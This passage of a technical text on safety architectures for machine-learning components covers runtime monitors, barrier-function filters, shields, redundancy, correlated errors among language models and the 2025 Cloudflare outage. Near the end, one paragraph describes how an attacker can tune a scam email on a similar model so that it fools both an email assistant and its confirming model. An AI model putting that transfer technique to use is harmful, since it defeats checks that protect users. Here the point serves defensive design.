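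*Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) uses a long-term and a short-term monitor. The long-term monitor checks a condition that was proved in advance to ensure the car will reach its next waypoint at an acceptable speed. The short-term monitor computes where the car could be in the near future and checks for collisions. If only the long-term check fails, the learned controller keeps driving while the software searches for a state the car could return to. If the short-term check also fails, the backup steers towards that state. This avoids interruptions over small deviations, but in the meantime the car is protected only over the short-term monitor's horizon. The search also relies on sampling, so it may not find a state to return to.

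Switching back and forth between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller keeps it stable on its own, because each may begin by undoing what the other has just done. The usual protection is to set a stricter condition for handing control back than for switching to the backup. Nesti and colleagues use an instability index for their pendulum that runs from 0 at rest to 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The backup takes over at 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. Musau and colleagues' racing car returned to its learned controller only after that controller had proposed safe commands for 25 consecutive control periods (1.25 seconds).

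The machine also needs time to respond to the new controller. The collision-avoidance system in the F-16 simulations was designed as if an aircraft starts turning as soon as it is commanded to, but a real aircraft has to roll first. A monitor that does not account for this delay switches too late. The robot's monitor would also switch too late if it left out the 0.2 seconds before the brakes engage.

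A machine can end up stranded even if its monitor handles every handover correctly. A warehouse robot, for example, could brake for every passer-by and still run out of battery partway through its route. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most driving monitors check for collisions and similar local dangers. Its own monitor also checks whether a command would leave the vehicle able to pass its remaining checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within its remaining budget.

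## Filters and limits that correct the component's output

Filters and limits change only the unsafe part of the output, and the learned component still controls the rest. For example, a robot near a wall slows down but otherwise goes where the network steers it. This is less disruptive than a backup controller, which takes over the whole task even if only one number in the network's command is wrong.

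### Fixed rules and ranges

The simplest correction is a fixed rule. Heiland and colleagues list this pattern as "Encapsulating ML Models within Rule-based Safeguards", and five of their sources describe it, a high number for their collection. A deterministic mechanism receives the model's prediction and determines what happens to it. The added mechanism makes the architecture more complex.

When the output is a number, the rule can be a clamp, which passes values inside a permitted range and moves any other value to the nearest limit. If the warehouse robot may drive at up to 1.5 m/s, the clamp is

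v = max(0, min(1.5, v_network))

A request for 2.5 m/s becomes 1.5 m/s, and a request for 0.8 m/s passes unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues also describe smooth clamps, which approach the limit gradually. A similar rule can limit how far the steering angle changes in one step, so that one bad image can't turn the wheels sharply.

A fixed limit is enough when the worst value it allows is tolerable in every situation the system can meet. For example, a purchasing model that may order at most 50 boxes of tape can waste at most the price of 50 boxes. A fixed limit does not suit a robot's speed, because 1.5 m/s is fine in an empty aisle but dangerous half a metre from a wall, and a limit low enough to be safe near the wall would make the robot useless in the aisle.

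Fixed rules work less well for perception. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) cites evidence that rules can only partly define human categories such as "pedestrian". For example, a rule can reject the detection of a pedestrian four metres tall but can't distinguish a kneeling worker from a sack of cement.

### A limit that tightens as the margin shrinks

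A control barrier function makes the limit depend on the situation. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes the safe states by a margin *h*, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its border and negative outside. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo showed that a system that starts inside such a set stays there if and only if the margin is not shrinking at any point on the border. His condition does not specify what the system should do before it reaches the border. Some later methods did not allow the margin to shrink anywhere, so a robot could never approach a wall.

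The current version lets the margin shrink, but more slowly the smaller it gets:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets the permitted rate. (Ames and colleagues allow any strictly increasing function of *h* that is zero at *h* = 0.) If the margin always shrinks as fast as the condition allows, it follows

h(t) = h(0) · e^(−αt)

which gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it. The filter then looks for the command *u* closest to the network's own command that still meets the condition:

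minimise ½‖u − u_network‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose a wall is 3 m ahead of the robot, the robot must keep a gap of 1 m, and α is 0.5 per second. The network outputs a speed command of 2.5 m/s.

1. The margin is the distance minus the required gap: h = 3 − 1 = 2 m.
2. Driving towards the wall at speed *v* shrinks the margin at that speed, so dh/dt = −v.
3. The condition becomes −v ≥ −0.5 × 2, which means that *v* may be at most 1.0 m/s.
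4. The closest permitted speed to 2.5 m/s is 1.0 m/s, and the filter sends that to the motors.

If the network had asked for 0.8 m/s, the filter would have changed nothing. As the robot gets closer, the limit falls.

| Distance to the wall | Margin | Highest speed allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.0 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.50 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.2 m | 0.10 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

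The filter limits only the robot's speed towards the wall. If the robot could move in any direction and the network also output a velocity of 0.5 m/s along the wall, the filter would not change that part of the command.

The value of α determines how early the filter intervenes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of setting as something industrial users need, because older filters based on sets of safe states typically intervene only at the border of the set. With α at 2 per second, the robot could keep moving at 2.5 m/s until the margin was down to 1.25 m. It would then have to slow down at 5 m/s², but its brakes in the earlier examples manage only 2 m/s². A high α therefore implicitly assumes strong brakes.

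The example also assumes that the robot takes up a new speed at once. If the network commands an acceleration instead, the distance to the wall changes at the current speed whatever the command is, so the filter has nothing to adjust. Hobbs and colleagues state the general requirement, which is that the rate of change of the margin must depend directly on the command. One remedy is to subtract the braking distance from the margin. If the brakes slow the robot at a rate *b*,

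h = d − 1 − v²/(2b)

and the condition limits the acceleration *a* to

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

When the robot is 3 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s, with *b* at 2 m/s², the margin is 1 m and the filter requires braking at 1.5 m/s² or more. At zero margin it requires exactly *b*, so the required braking never exceeds what the brakes can deliver unless the margin becomes negative. The margin calculation uses the same stopping distance as the Simplex monitor and adds the 1 m gap. The filter brakes earlier and more gently than the monitor, which brakes fully only when the robot is almost at the border.

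### Conflicts, dead ends and wrong margins

Sometimes no available command meets the condition. If the wall in the speed filter example is replaced by a worker 3 m away who walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the margin shrinks at *v* + 1.5, so *v* may be at most 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 m/s. The robot has to reverse, and if it can't, the optimisation has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that show in advance where such conflicts between safety and the motors' limits can't arise, though only for systems with linear equations. Where conflicts can't be ruled out, the designer has to decide what the robot does when there is no solution, and full braking is the obvious choice.

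A filter that keeps a robot safe can also stop it from reaching its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) deals with unwanted resting points and endless loops that such filters create. For example, if the network steers straight at a target behind the middle of a pillar, the safe command closest to "forward" may be "stop", and the robot stays there until somebody moves it.

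Small errors do limited harm. Ames and colleagues point out that noise or an inexact model may push a system out of the safe set, and the condition then drives it back. In the wall example, a margin of −0.2 m forces the robot to retreat at 0.1 m/s or faster. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, extended the theory to systems whose motion deviates from the equations, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly. The filter also can't correct an error in the margin itself. If the scanner overestimates the distance by 20 cm, the robot stops 80 cm from the wall. The filter, like the Simplex monitor, therefore has to get its distance from the laser scanner, not from the network it corrects.

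### Shields for discrete decisions

Some learned components choose between separate actions, such as opening or closing a valve, and the rules for them often concern order and timing. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues write such rules in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "in the next step", and compile them into a component called a shield. While a policy check on an agent's tool calls typically checks only the current call, a shield also looks ahead and blocks any action after which it could no longer guarantee that the rule will be kept.

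One of the examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. A program builds the shield like this:

1. It translates the rule into an automaton, a set of states with transitions between them, in which breaking the rule leads to an error state.
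2. It takes a second automaton from the designer, which describes roughly how the environment can behave. For the tank, this contains the flow rates but nothing about the heater.
3. It combines the two into a game with 602 states, in which the environment chooses the next water level and the controller chooses "open" or "close".
4. It finds all states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, however the environment plays.
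5. It permits only the actions that are certain to lead to one of those states.

The finished shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a limit that does not appear in the rule. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds and can let in 6 litres in that time, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank.

The shield can be placed before the learned component, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The second placement also works for a finished model that was trained without a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield intervenes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the designer's description could then force a violation.

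Shields were tested during training on robots in two small grid worlds, a simulated car driving round a block, the submarine game Seaquest and a water tank. Each shield for the grids, car and tank took about two seconds or less to build. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield stopped the submarine from breaking the two rules about when to surface, and the score stayed about the same. The shield has to remain after training, because a component whose unsafe choices are always corrected may never learn to avoid them.

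The conditions in Seaquest were also favourable, because the shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, while the learned component saw only the screen. A warehouse has no such source of perfect information. The designer's description of the environment can also be wrong. If a broken valve lets in 3 litres a second, the inflow is outside the range that the shield was built for and the guarantee no longer holds. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that needing such a description is the main drawback, but argue that without one nobody can tell which actions are safe.

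Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites versions for probabilistic rules, multiple agents and environments the agent can only partly observe. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the user set a probability the shield must enforce, and leaves out features of the environment that don't affect safety because the calculation otherwise soon becomes too large. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits a problem into parts and computes their shields in parallel, but still identifies scaling as the area that needs improvement.

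### A worst-case value for an uncertain estimate

A filter can make a perception component's estimates more cautious before other software uses them. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vehicle following another on a motorway. The safe gap depends on how hard the leading vehicle can brake, which depends on the friction between its tyres and the road. If a learned component underestimates this friction, the follower drives too close. Conventional software avoids the problem by always assuming the highest possible friction, 1.1 in this example, which makes the gap unnecessarily long on a wet road.

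The first pattern, the uncertainty supervisor, receives the friction estimate and the probability that it is too low. If that probability exceeds a fixed threshold, the supervisor replaces the estimate with 1.1. The second pattern, the safety margin selector, receives a probability distribution and picks a value high enough that the probability of the true friction exceeding it is no greater than the threshold. If the distribution is normal with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the threshold is one in a million, the selector adds about 4.75 standard deviations and outputs roughly 0.90. Both patterns have an adaptive version whose threshold depends on the situation, for example one in 100,000 while a driver is supervising and one in a million otherwise.

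Groß and colleagues simulated the average gap that each design requires at 60 to 80 km/h, for an automatic system that reacts in 0.1 seconds and for one that reacts in 0.8 seconds, about as fast as a person.

| Friction value used | Gap at 0.1 s | Gap at 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Always the worst case | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| Estimate with a fixed allowance for error | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
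| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best version shortened the gap by about 29% for the fast system and 13% for the slow one. These figures are based on assumed weather and an assumed normal distribution of errors, and no learned component was involved. The benefit disappears when the estimates are poor. With a friction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, neither pattern improved on the worst case, as expected, since 4.75 standard deviations would take the value well past 1.1.

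Fenn and colleagues, who call this pattern value overriding, object that it works only if the uncertainty estimate is right. Learned components can be confidently wrong, especially on unfamiliar or manipulated inputs, and the filter lets these confident errors through. The pattern also needs a worst-case value that somebody can establish independently. Friction has such a value, but when the component detects whether a person is in the aisle, the worst case is always "yes", and a robot that assumed this whenever it was unsure would be stopped much of the time. The adaptive versions must also recognise the situation correctly, which can reintroduce the perception problem.

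Fenn and colleagues also think that aviation is unlikely to accept the pattern in its present form, particularly for critical functions. Aircraft designers keep safety margins partly for unforeseen conditions, and the pattern gives up some of that margin for better performance. This is a fair objection when the pattern would replace a worst-case assumption that already works, but it is weaker when the designer would otherwise use the raw estimate, because the pattern then only adds caution.

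### Enlarging the box around an object

Object detectors usually mark each object in a picture with a rectangular box. If the box is too small or slightly misplaced, part of the object lies in space that the planning software treats as empty. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) proposed enlarging every box after detection instead of retraining the detector until it is perfect. In *Unaligned but Safe* (2022), Schuster, Seferis and colleagues proved how much enlargement is needed.

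Their proof uses a common measure of accuracy called intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover together. If this ratio never falls below *q*, then multiplying the width and height of the predicted box by

k = (2 − q)/q

around its centre always covers the true box, and no smaller factor is certain to.

In an example of the worst case, a worker is 100 pixels wide and the predicted box has the right height but covers only the left 50 pixels, so *q* is 0.5. The centre of the box is 25 pixels from the worker's left edge and 75 from the right edge. The box extends 25 pixels to either side of its centre and must extend 75 to cover the worker, so *k* is 3. Because the enlargement is symmetrical, the new box also includes 50 pixels of empty floor on the left.

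Schuster and colleagues compared the proven factor with the widths that a standard detector needed for cars in simulated street scenes.

| Lowest overlap *q* | Proven factor | Largest factor measured | Average factor measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

The proven factor greatly enlarges the boxes of an inaccurate detector. At *q* = 0.5, every box grows to nine times its area, although the average car needed only 8% more width. Using the measured maximum would enlarge the boxes less, but then the safety argument depends on the test pictures containing the worst case. If the planning software already keeps a distance from objects, that distance can replace part of the enlargement. With an overlap of at least 0.9, a buffer of 82 cm on each side of a car makes further enlargement unnecessary.

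The guarantee doesn't cover objects that the detector misses, because they have no box to enlarge. Schuster and colleagues leave this large gap for later work. Fenn and colleagues make it their main criticism and conclude that the pattern has to be combined with others, such as a second detector with different sensors. The proof also assumes a minimum overlap, which in practice comes from testing. For the warehouse robot, enlarging the box would help protect a worker whose leg sticks out of it, but not the kneeling worker whom the network misses entirely.

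### Tests on learned controllers and robots

Filters perform best when the equations of motion are known. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), unfiltered learned controllers broke their limits in 0.6% to 7.0% of runs. A filter that, like Black-Box Simplex, carried out only checked plans reduced this to zero under nominal conditions. A complete decision took under 0.5 ms, while conventional optimisation took 12 to 35 ms on average to compute the plan.

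The first version of this filter, however, rejected most of the network's plans because it also required each new plan to improve sufficiently on the old one. It accepted only 35.7% of the plans for a vehicle and 4.4% of those for a robot arm. A designer who looked only at the safety record could easily have missed that the filter was discarding nearly all of the arm's plans. A more tolerant test raised the acceptance rates to 98.3% and 97.1%, and the proof that the system reaches its goal still held.

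Robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, are a harder test for filters. A robot that never moves has no collisions, so researchers also count safe successes, which *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) defines as tasks completed without touching any obstacle. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a filter lowered the share of runs with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised safe successes from 29.4% to 50.4%. Overall task success barely changed, falling from 62.9% to 61.4%. More than a quarter of the runs still ended in a collision, although the theory guarantees safety when its assumptions hold.

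*VLPSA* (2026) shows how those assumptions fail. Its filter protects the robot's whole body but relies on the robot moving at the speed the filter commands, an assumption that fails on contact. When the simulated robot touched an object's collision shape, which can extend beyond the visible object, contact forces could push the robot off course and into the object itself. In one group of tasks, the filter nearly doubled safe successes but reduced total successes, partly because the model tried to pick up objects that the filter did not allow it to touch.

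A filter that pushes a robot aside can also cause new mistakes, because it may put the robot in a position that wasn't in the demonstrations its network was trained on. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), robots working near a person completed 43% of their tasks with a control barrier function and 80% with a filter that kept them on their intended path. This result favors correcting the warehouse robot's speed first, and its steering only when slowing down isn't enough.

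A filter loses much of its guarantee when its safety margin comes from a learned model. The filters in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) take their safety rule from a written instruction. They reduced collisions, but when they worked from images, the robot still collided in 46% to 72% of runs on the two tasks tested this way. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses a learned model to predict the results of the robot's actions, and tightens the filter when recent predictions have been wrong. This improved safety in simulation and on real robots, but the filter can react only after the model has started to make errors, and it has no formal guarantee.

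## Redundant and diverse components

Monitors and filters need a rule that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, and for many learned components nobody can write that rule. When the warehouse robot's network outputs "the aisle is empty", the output looks the same whether or not a worker is kneeling there. A second component that does the same job gives the system another answer to compare with the first. This helps only if the second component is usually right when the first is wrong. A copy of the robot's network wouldn't help, because it would miss the worker too when given the same picture.

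Engineers took the idea of redundancy from hardware. Physical parts wear out at different times, so a spare usually still works when the original breaks. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports a NASA experiment, cautions that this reasoning does not apply directly to software, because software fails through design faults. A gap in a neural network's training data is much closer to a design fault than to physical wear.

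### Voting, comparing, or letting either channel act

In a voting system, three or more components do the same job and the majority answer wins. Numbers rarely match exactly, so a voter can take the middle value instead. If three networks propose steering angles of 12, 3 and 4 degrees, the robot steers 4 degrees. When each component fails independently with probability *p*, at least two of the three fail with probability

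3p²(1 − p) + p³

For *p* = 0.001 this is about 3 in a million. If *p* is above one half, voting makes the system worse.

Two components are enough to detect a disagreement but not to tell which one is wrong, so the system needs a safe fallback when they differ. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early examples. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps on separate processors. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could still fly and land safely without it. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

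A third arrangement lets each channel make the system safe on its own. The robot's network and its laser scanner could each set a speed limit, and the robot would keep to the lower one. The robot then hits somebody only if both channels miss the person. However, it also stops needlessly more often, because a false alarm in either channel is enough to halt it.

Comparing the two components' answers can reveal a fault even when both are wrong. If the answers differ, the system detects the disagreement and shuts down. An error goes undetected only when both components give the same wrong answer.

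### What a small correlation does

Suppose two components each fail on a given input with probability *p*, and their failures have correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Then

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The term *p*² is the probability under independence, and the rest comes from weaknesses the components share. With *p* = 0.001 and *ρ* = 0.1, the sum is 0.000001 + 0.0000999, or about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million under independence.

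Dividing the joint failure probability by *p* gives the probability that the second component fails given that the first has failed, p + ρ(1 − p). This number is more useful for containment because it is the share of the first component's failures that the second won't catch.

| Correlation *ρ* | Both fail (*p* = 0.001) | Second fails, given that the first has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
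| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |

When *ρ* is much larger than *p*, the probability of a double failure is roughly *ρp*. If the correlation stays the same, making each component ten times less likely to fail makes double failures only about ten times rarer, rather than the hundred times rarer they would be if failures were independent.

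### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and the programs' results go to a vote. Supporters hoped that correlations between the programs' failures would be negligible. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student independently wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

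Every program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that the screening would not remove shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the 241 results per input with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have coincided on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed only 936 times in total, so chance alone would have produced less than one shared failure on average.

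The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification. They also stressed that they had tested only one application and had not shown that N-version programming doesn't work.

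### The replies

The experiment annoyed supporters of the method, especially Algirdas Avižienis, who later co-wrote the taxonomy that separates faults, errors and failures. Knight and Leveson answered the objections one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

Critics blamed the coincident failures on casual programming and inadequate testing. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than the critics had published for their own experiments, though they conceded that one set of the critics' tests may have been unusually hard. The critics also said the task was too small to allow much diversity, because its specification was six pages long and theirs was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that the longer specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate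 results, which left programmers less room to differ.

The critics' strongest evidence was an experiment in which six teams produced hardly any identical faults. Knight and Leveson objected that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Nobody had tested those six programs for statistical independence. The NASA experiment included that test on 20 programs written with methods close to the critics' own, and also found dependent failures.

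Knight and Leveson disagreed with a critic about what counts as a failure in a voting system. The critic argued that the system fails only when the erroneous answers are similar, since otherwise no majority forms. Knight and Leveson also counted a missing answer as a failure. The critic's definition suits the railway signals, which can turn red when there is no answer, while Knight and Leveson's suits an aircraft, which has to keep flying.

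Voting reduced failures in both Knight and Leveson's experiment and NASA's. In the first, groups of three programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs, some 17 times less often than single programs. In the second, the failure rate fell from 0.6% to 0.02%. Critics objected to reliability predictions that multiply failure rates as if the programs failed independently.

### The experiment again, with coding agents

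N-version programming stayed rare partly because extra versions were expensive, and coding agents have removed most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, of which 48 passed the same kind of screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

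Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and groups of three failed on 131. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because more than half of all the single-program failures came from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and could be outvoted by two better ones. The worst group of three still failed 419 times. Voting works well against an outlier but can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

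Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same on 224 programming problems with twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved 24% of the expected gain. Changing the programming language or the prompt made little difference, and failures coincided even more on edge cases, where a backup is most needed.

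### Learned components that make the same mistakes

In those experiments the models wrote ordinary programs that then voted. When the voters are learned components, they may share their training data as well. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a training set is necessarily incomplete. If the robot's training pictures show hardly anyone crouching, a second network trained on them will probably miss the kneeling worker for the same reason as the first.

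Language models from different companies are not fully independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that vendors train on overlapping public text and sometimes adapt or imitate the same base models. To measure the result, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two large sets of multiple-choice answers to check how often two models picked the same wrong option when both were wrong.

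| Answers from | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across different companies and architectures. This is a problem for designers, who would naturally pick the two best models available.

Newer models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each was wrong about 8% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With these numbers, the formula predicts that two judges will both be wrong on about 4.8% of questions, 7.4 times the 0.64% expected if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues measured a similar ratio of 7.7. A majority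 vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, only slightly better than the average judge's 92%.

Hossain and colleagues also express the loss as an equivalent number of independent components:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three judges provide about as much statistical evidence as 1.4 independent judges. This figure does not predict how accurate a vote will be, but it shows how little is gained by adding similar judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between rough numerical estimates by different small language models. At that correlation, 30 estimates provide as much evidence as 1.65 independent ones.

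Weaker models can supply some of the missing diversity. The errors of leading models and small open-weight ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of independent judges the group was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a component that errs independently can still make a vote less accurate if it errs often. The mixed group's vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the vote of the three leading models alone. On a different set of questions, about the safety of answers, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

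A majority vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

Pairwise correlations also understate the risk that all the models in a large group fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, so voting could not have produced the right answer to those. Chen's estimate from pairwise correlations was only 2.3%. The measured rate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, but a designer should still count the whole group's joint failures directly instead of estimating them from pairs.

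All these correlations come from ordinary questions, but attackers choose their inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that misleading inputs can carry over from one model to another and that tampering with shared training text can affect several models at once. Someone who wants a scam to pass the email assistant's spam check can refine it privately on a similar model. If the assistant uses a second model for confirmation, the attacker can also test against that model and send only messages that fool both. For such messages the correlation is close to 1, whatever it was in the designers' tests.

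### What each kind of diversity protects against

Diverse components can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the fault in question. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) splits the error of a learned component into parts, which helps match the remedy to the cause. Approximation error arises because the chosen type of model can't represent the right answer exactly. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample. Optimisation error arises because training doesn't find the best solution for those data.

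The table applies this to a second channel for the warehouse robot and adds differences in sensing.

| What differs | What it protects against | What the two channels still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting point of training | Optimisation error | Data, type of model, camera |
| Training data, collected separately | Gaps, wrong labels and tampering in one data set | Type of model, camera, whatever both collections left out |
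| Type of model | Approximation error | Gaps in the data, camera |
| A second camera elsewhere on the robot | A dirty or broken lens, a blocked view | Darkness, glare, confusing patterns |
| A sensor with another physical principle, such as a laser scanner | Darkness and printed patterns | Thick fog, objects outside both fields of view, power supply |

Retraining the same network from a new random start is the easiest way to make a second component differ from the first, but it protects against the fewest faults. It would not have helped detect the kneeling worker, because the training data included nobody in that pose. Training on a separate data set would help if its collectors happened to photograph people crouching. A laser scanner needs no such examples, because it measures distance without having to recognise anything. It could still miss the worker if its beam passed overhead.

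### Separate sensing channels in a vehicle

Perception Simplex, the automated-driving design that Bansal and colleagues extended, combines several of these differences, because its laser channel has its own sensor and uses a conventional algorithm instead of a learned one. Either channel can make the car brake. The laser channel cannot drive the car by itself, but it is sufficient to prevent a collision with a stationary obstacle.

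The designers simulated runs in which they disabled the learned driver's response to an obstacle. These runs are a fair test of whether the second channel works when the first has failed. But they cannot show whether the two channels tend to fail together, because disabling the response could not affect the scanner, while rain, dirt or a power fault could affect both channels. Independent evidence would require someone other than the designers to record how often both channels miss the same obstacle on real roads.

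Fenn and colleagues report an objection from supporters of a rival architecture, who expect that the main system's perception will always be better equipped and more capable than a monitor's. That is probably true, but a channel that only has to detect objects needs less capability than one that must understand the scene.

Proving independence is the harder problem. Suppose each channel fails dangerously in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. If the failures have a correlation of 0.01, this happens about once in 990,000 hours. A single car driving day and night would average one such hour every 113 years, so ordinary road tests can't distinguish between the two cases. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli likewise concluded that, at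 the reliability life-critical systems need, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

Designers can instead search for causes that could disable all the redundant components together. Knight and Leveson recommended this in 1986, pointing out that hardware engineers don't trust redundancy alone but look for such causes and change the design to remove them. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. On the warehouse robot, the search would start with the battery that feeds both the camera and the scanner, the bracket that holds them, and the single processor board that receives their data.

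## Stopping a failure from spreading to other services

A search for shared causes of failure has to include parts that do different jobs. In large online systems, services with unrelated purposes run on the same servers, read files from the same database and wait for one another's responses. A fault in a learned component can therefore take down services that never use its output. This happened at Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, in November 2025.

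### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Requests for a customer's website pass through a Cloudflare program called the core proxy. One of its modules, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers can block requests based on the score. A separate file lists the model's input features. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in the network, because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

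According to the account Cloudflare (2025) published the same day, engineers had changed permissions in the database that produces the feature file, which made a second set of tables visible. The query that generates the file did not specify which set to read, so it began to return duplicates. The file normally lists about 60 features, but the new version listed more than 200, the module's limit. The code checked this limit but did not handle a file that exceeded it, so the proxy crashed and visitors saw error pages.

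| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change |
| 11:28 | Customers' visitors get the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two dependent services around the failing proxy |
| 13:37 | The team focuses on restoring an older feature file |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the distribution of new files and finish testing an old one |
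| 14:30 | The correct file is in place worldwide, and most traffic flows again |
| 14:40–15:30 | A backlog of login attempts overloads the customer dashboard |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

By this timeline, the main disruption lasted about three hours. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, puts it at about two hours and ten minutes.

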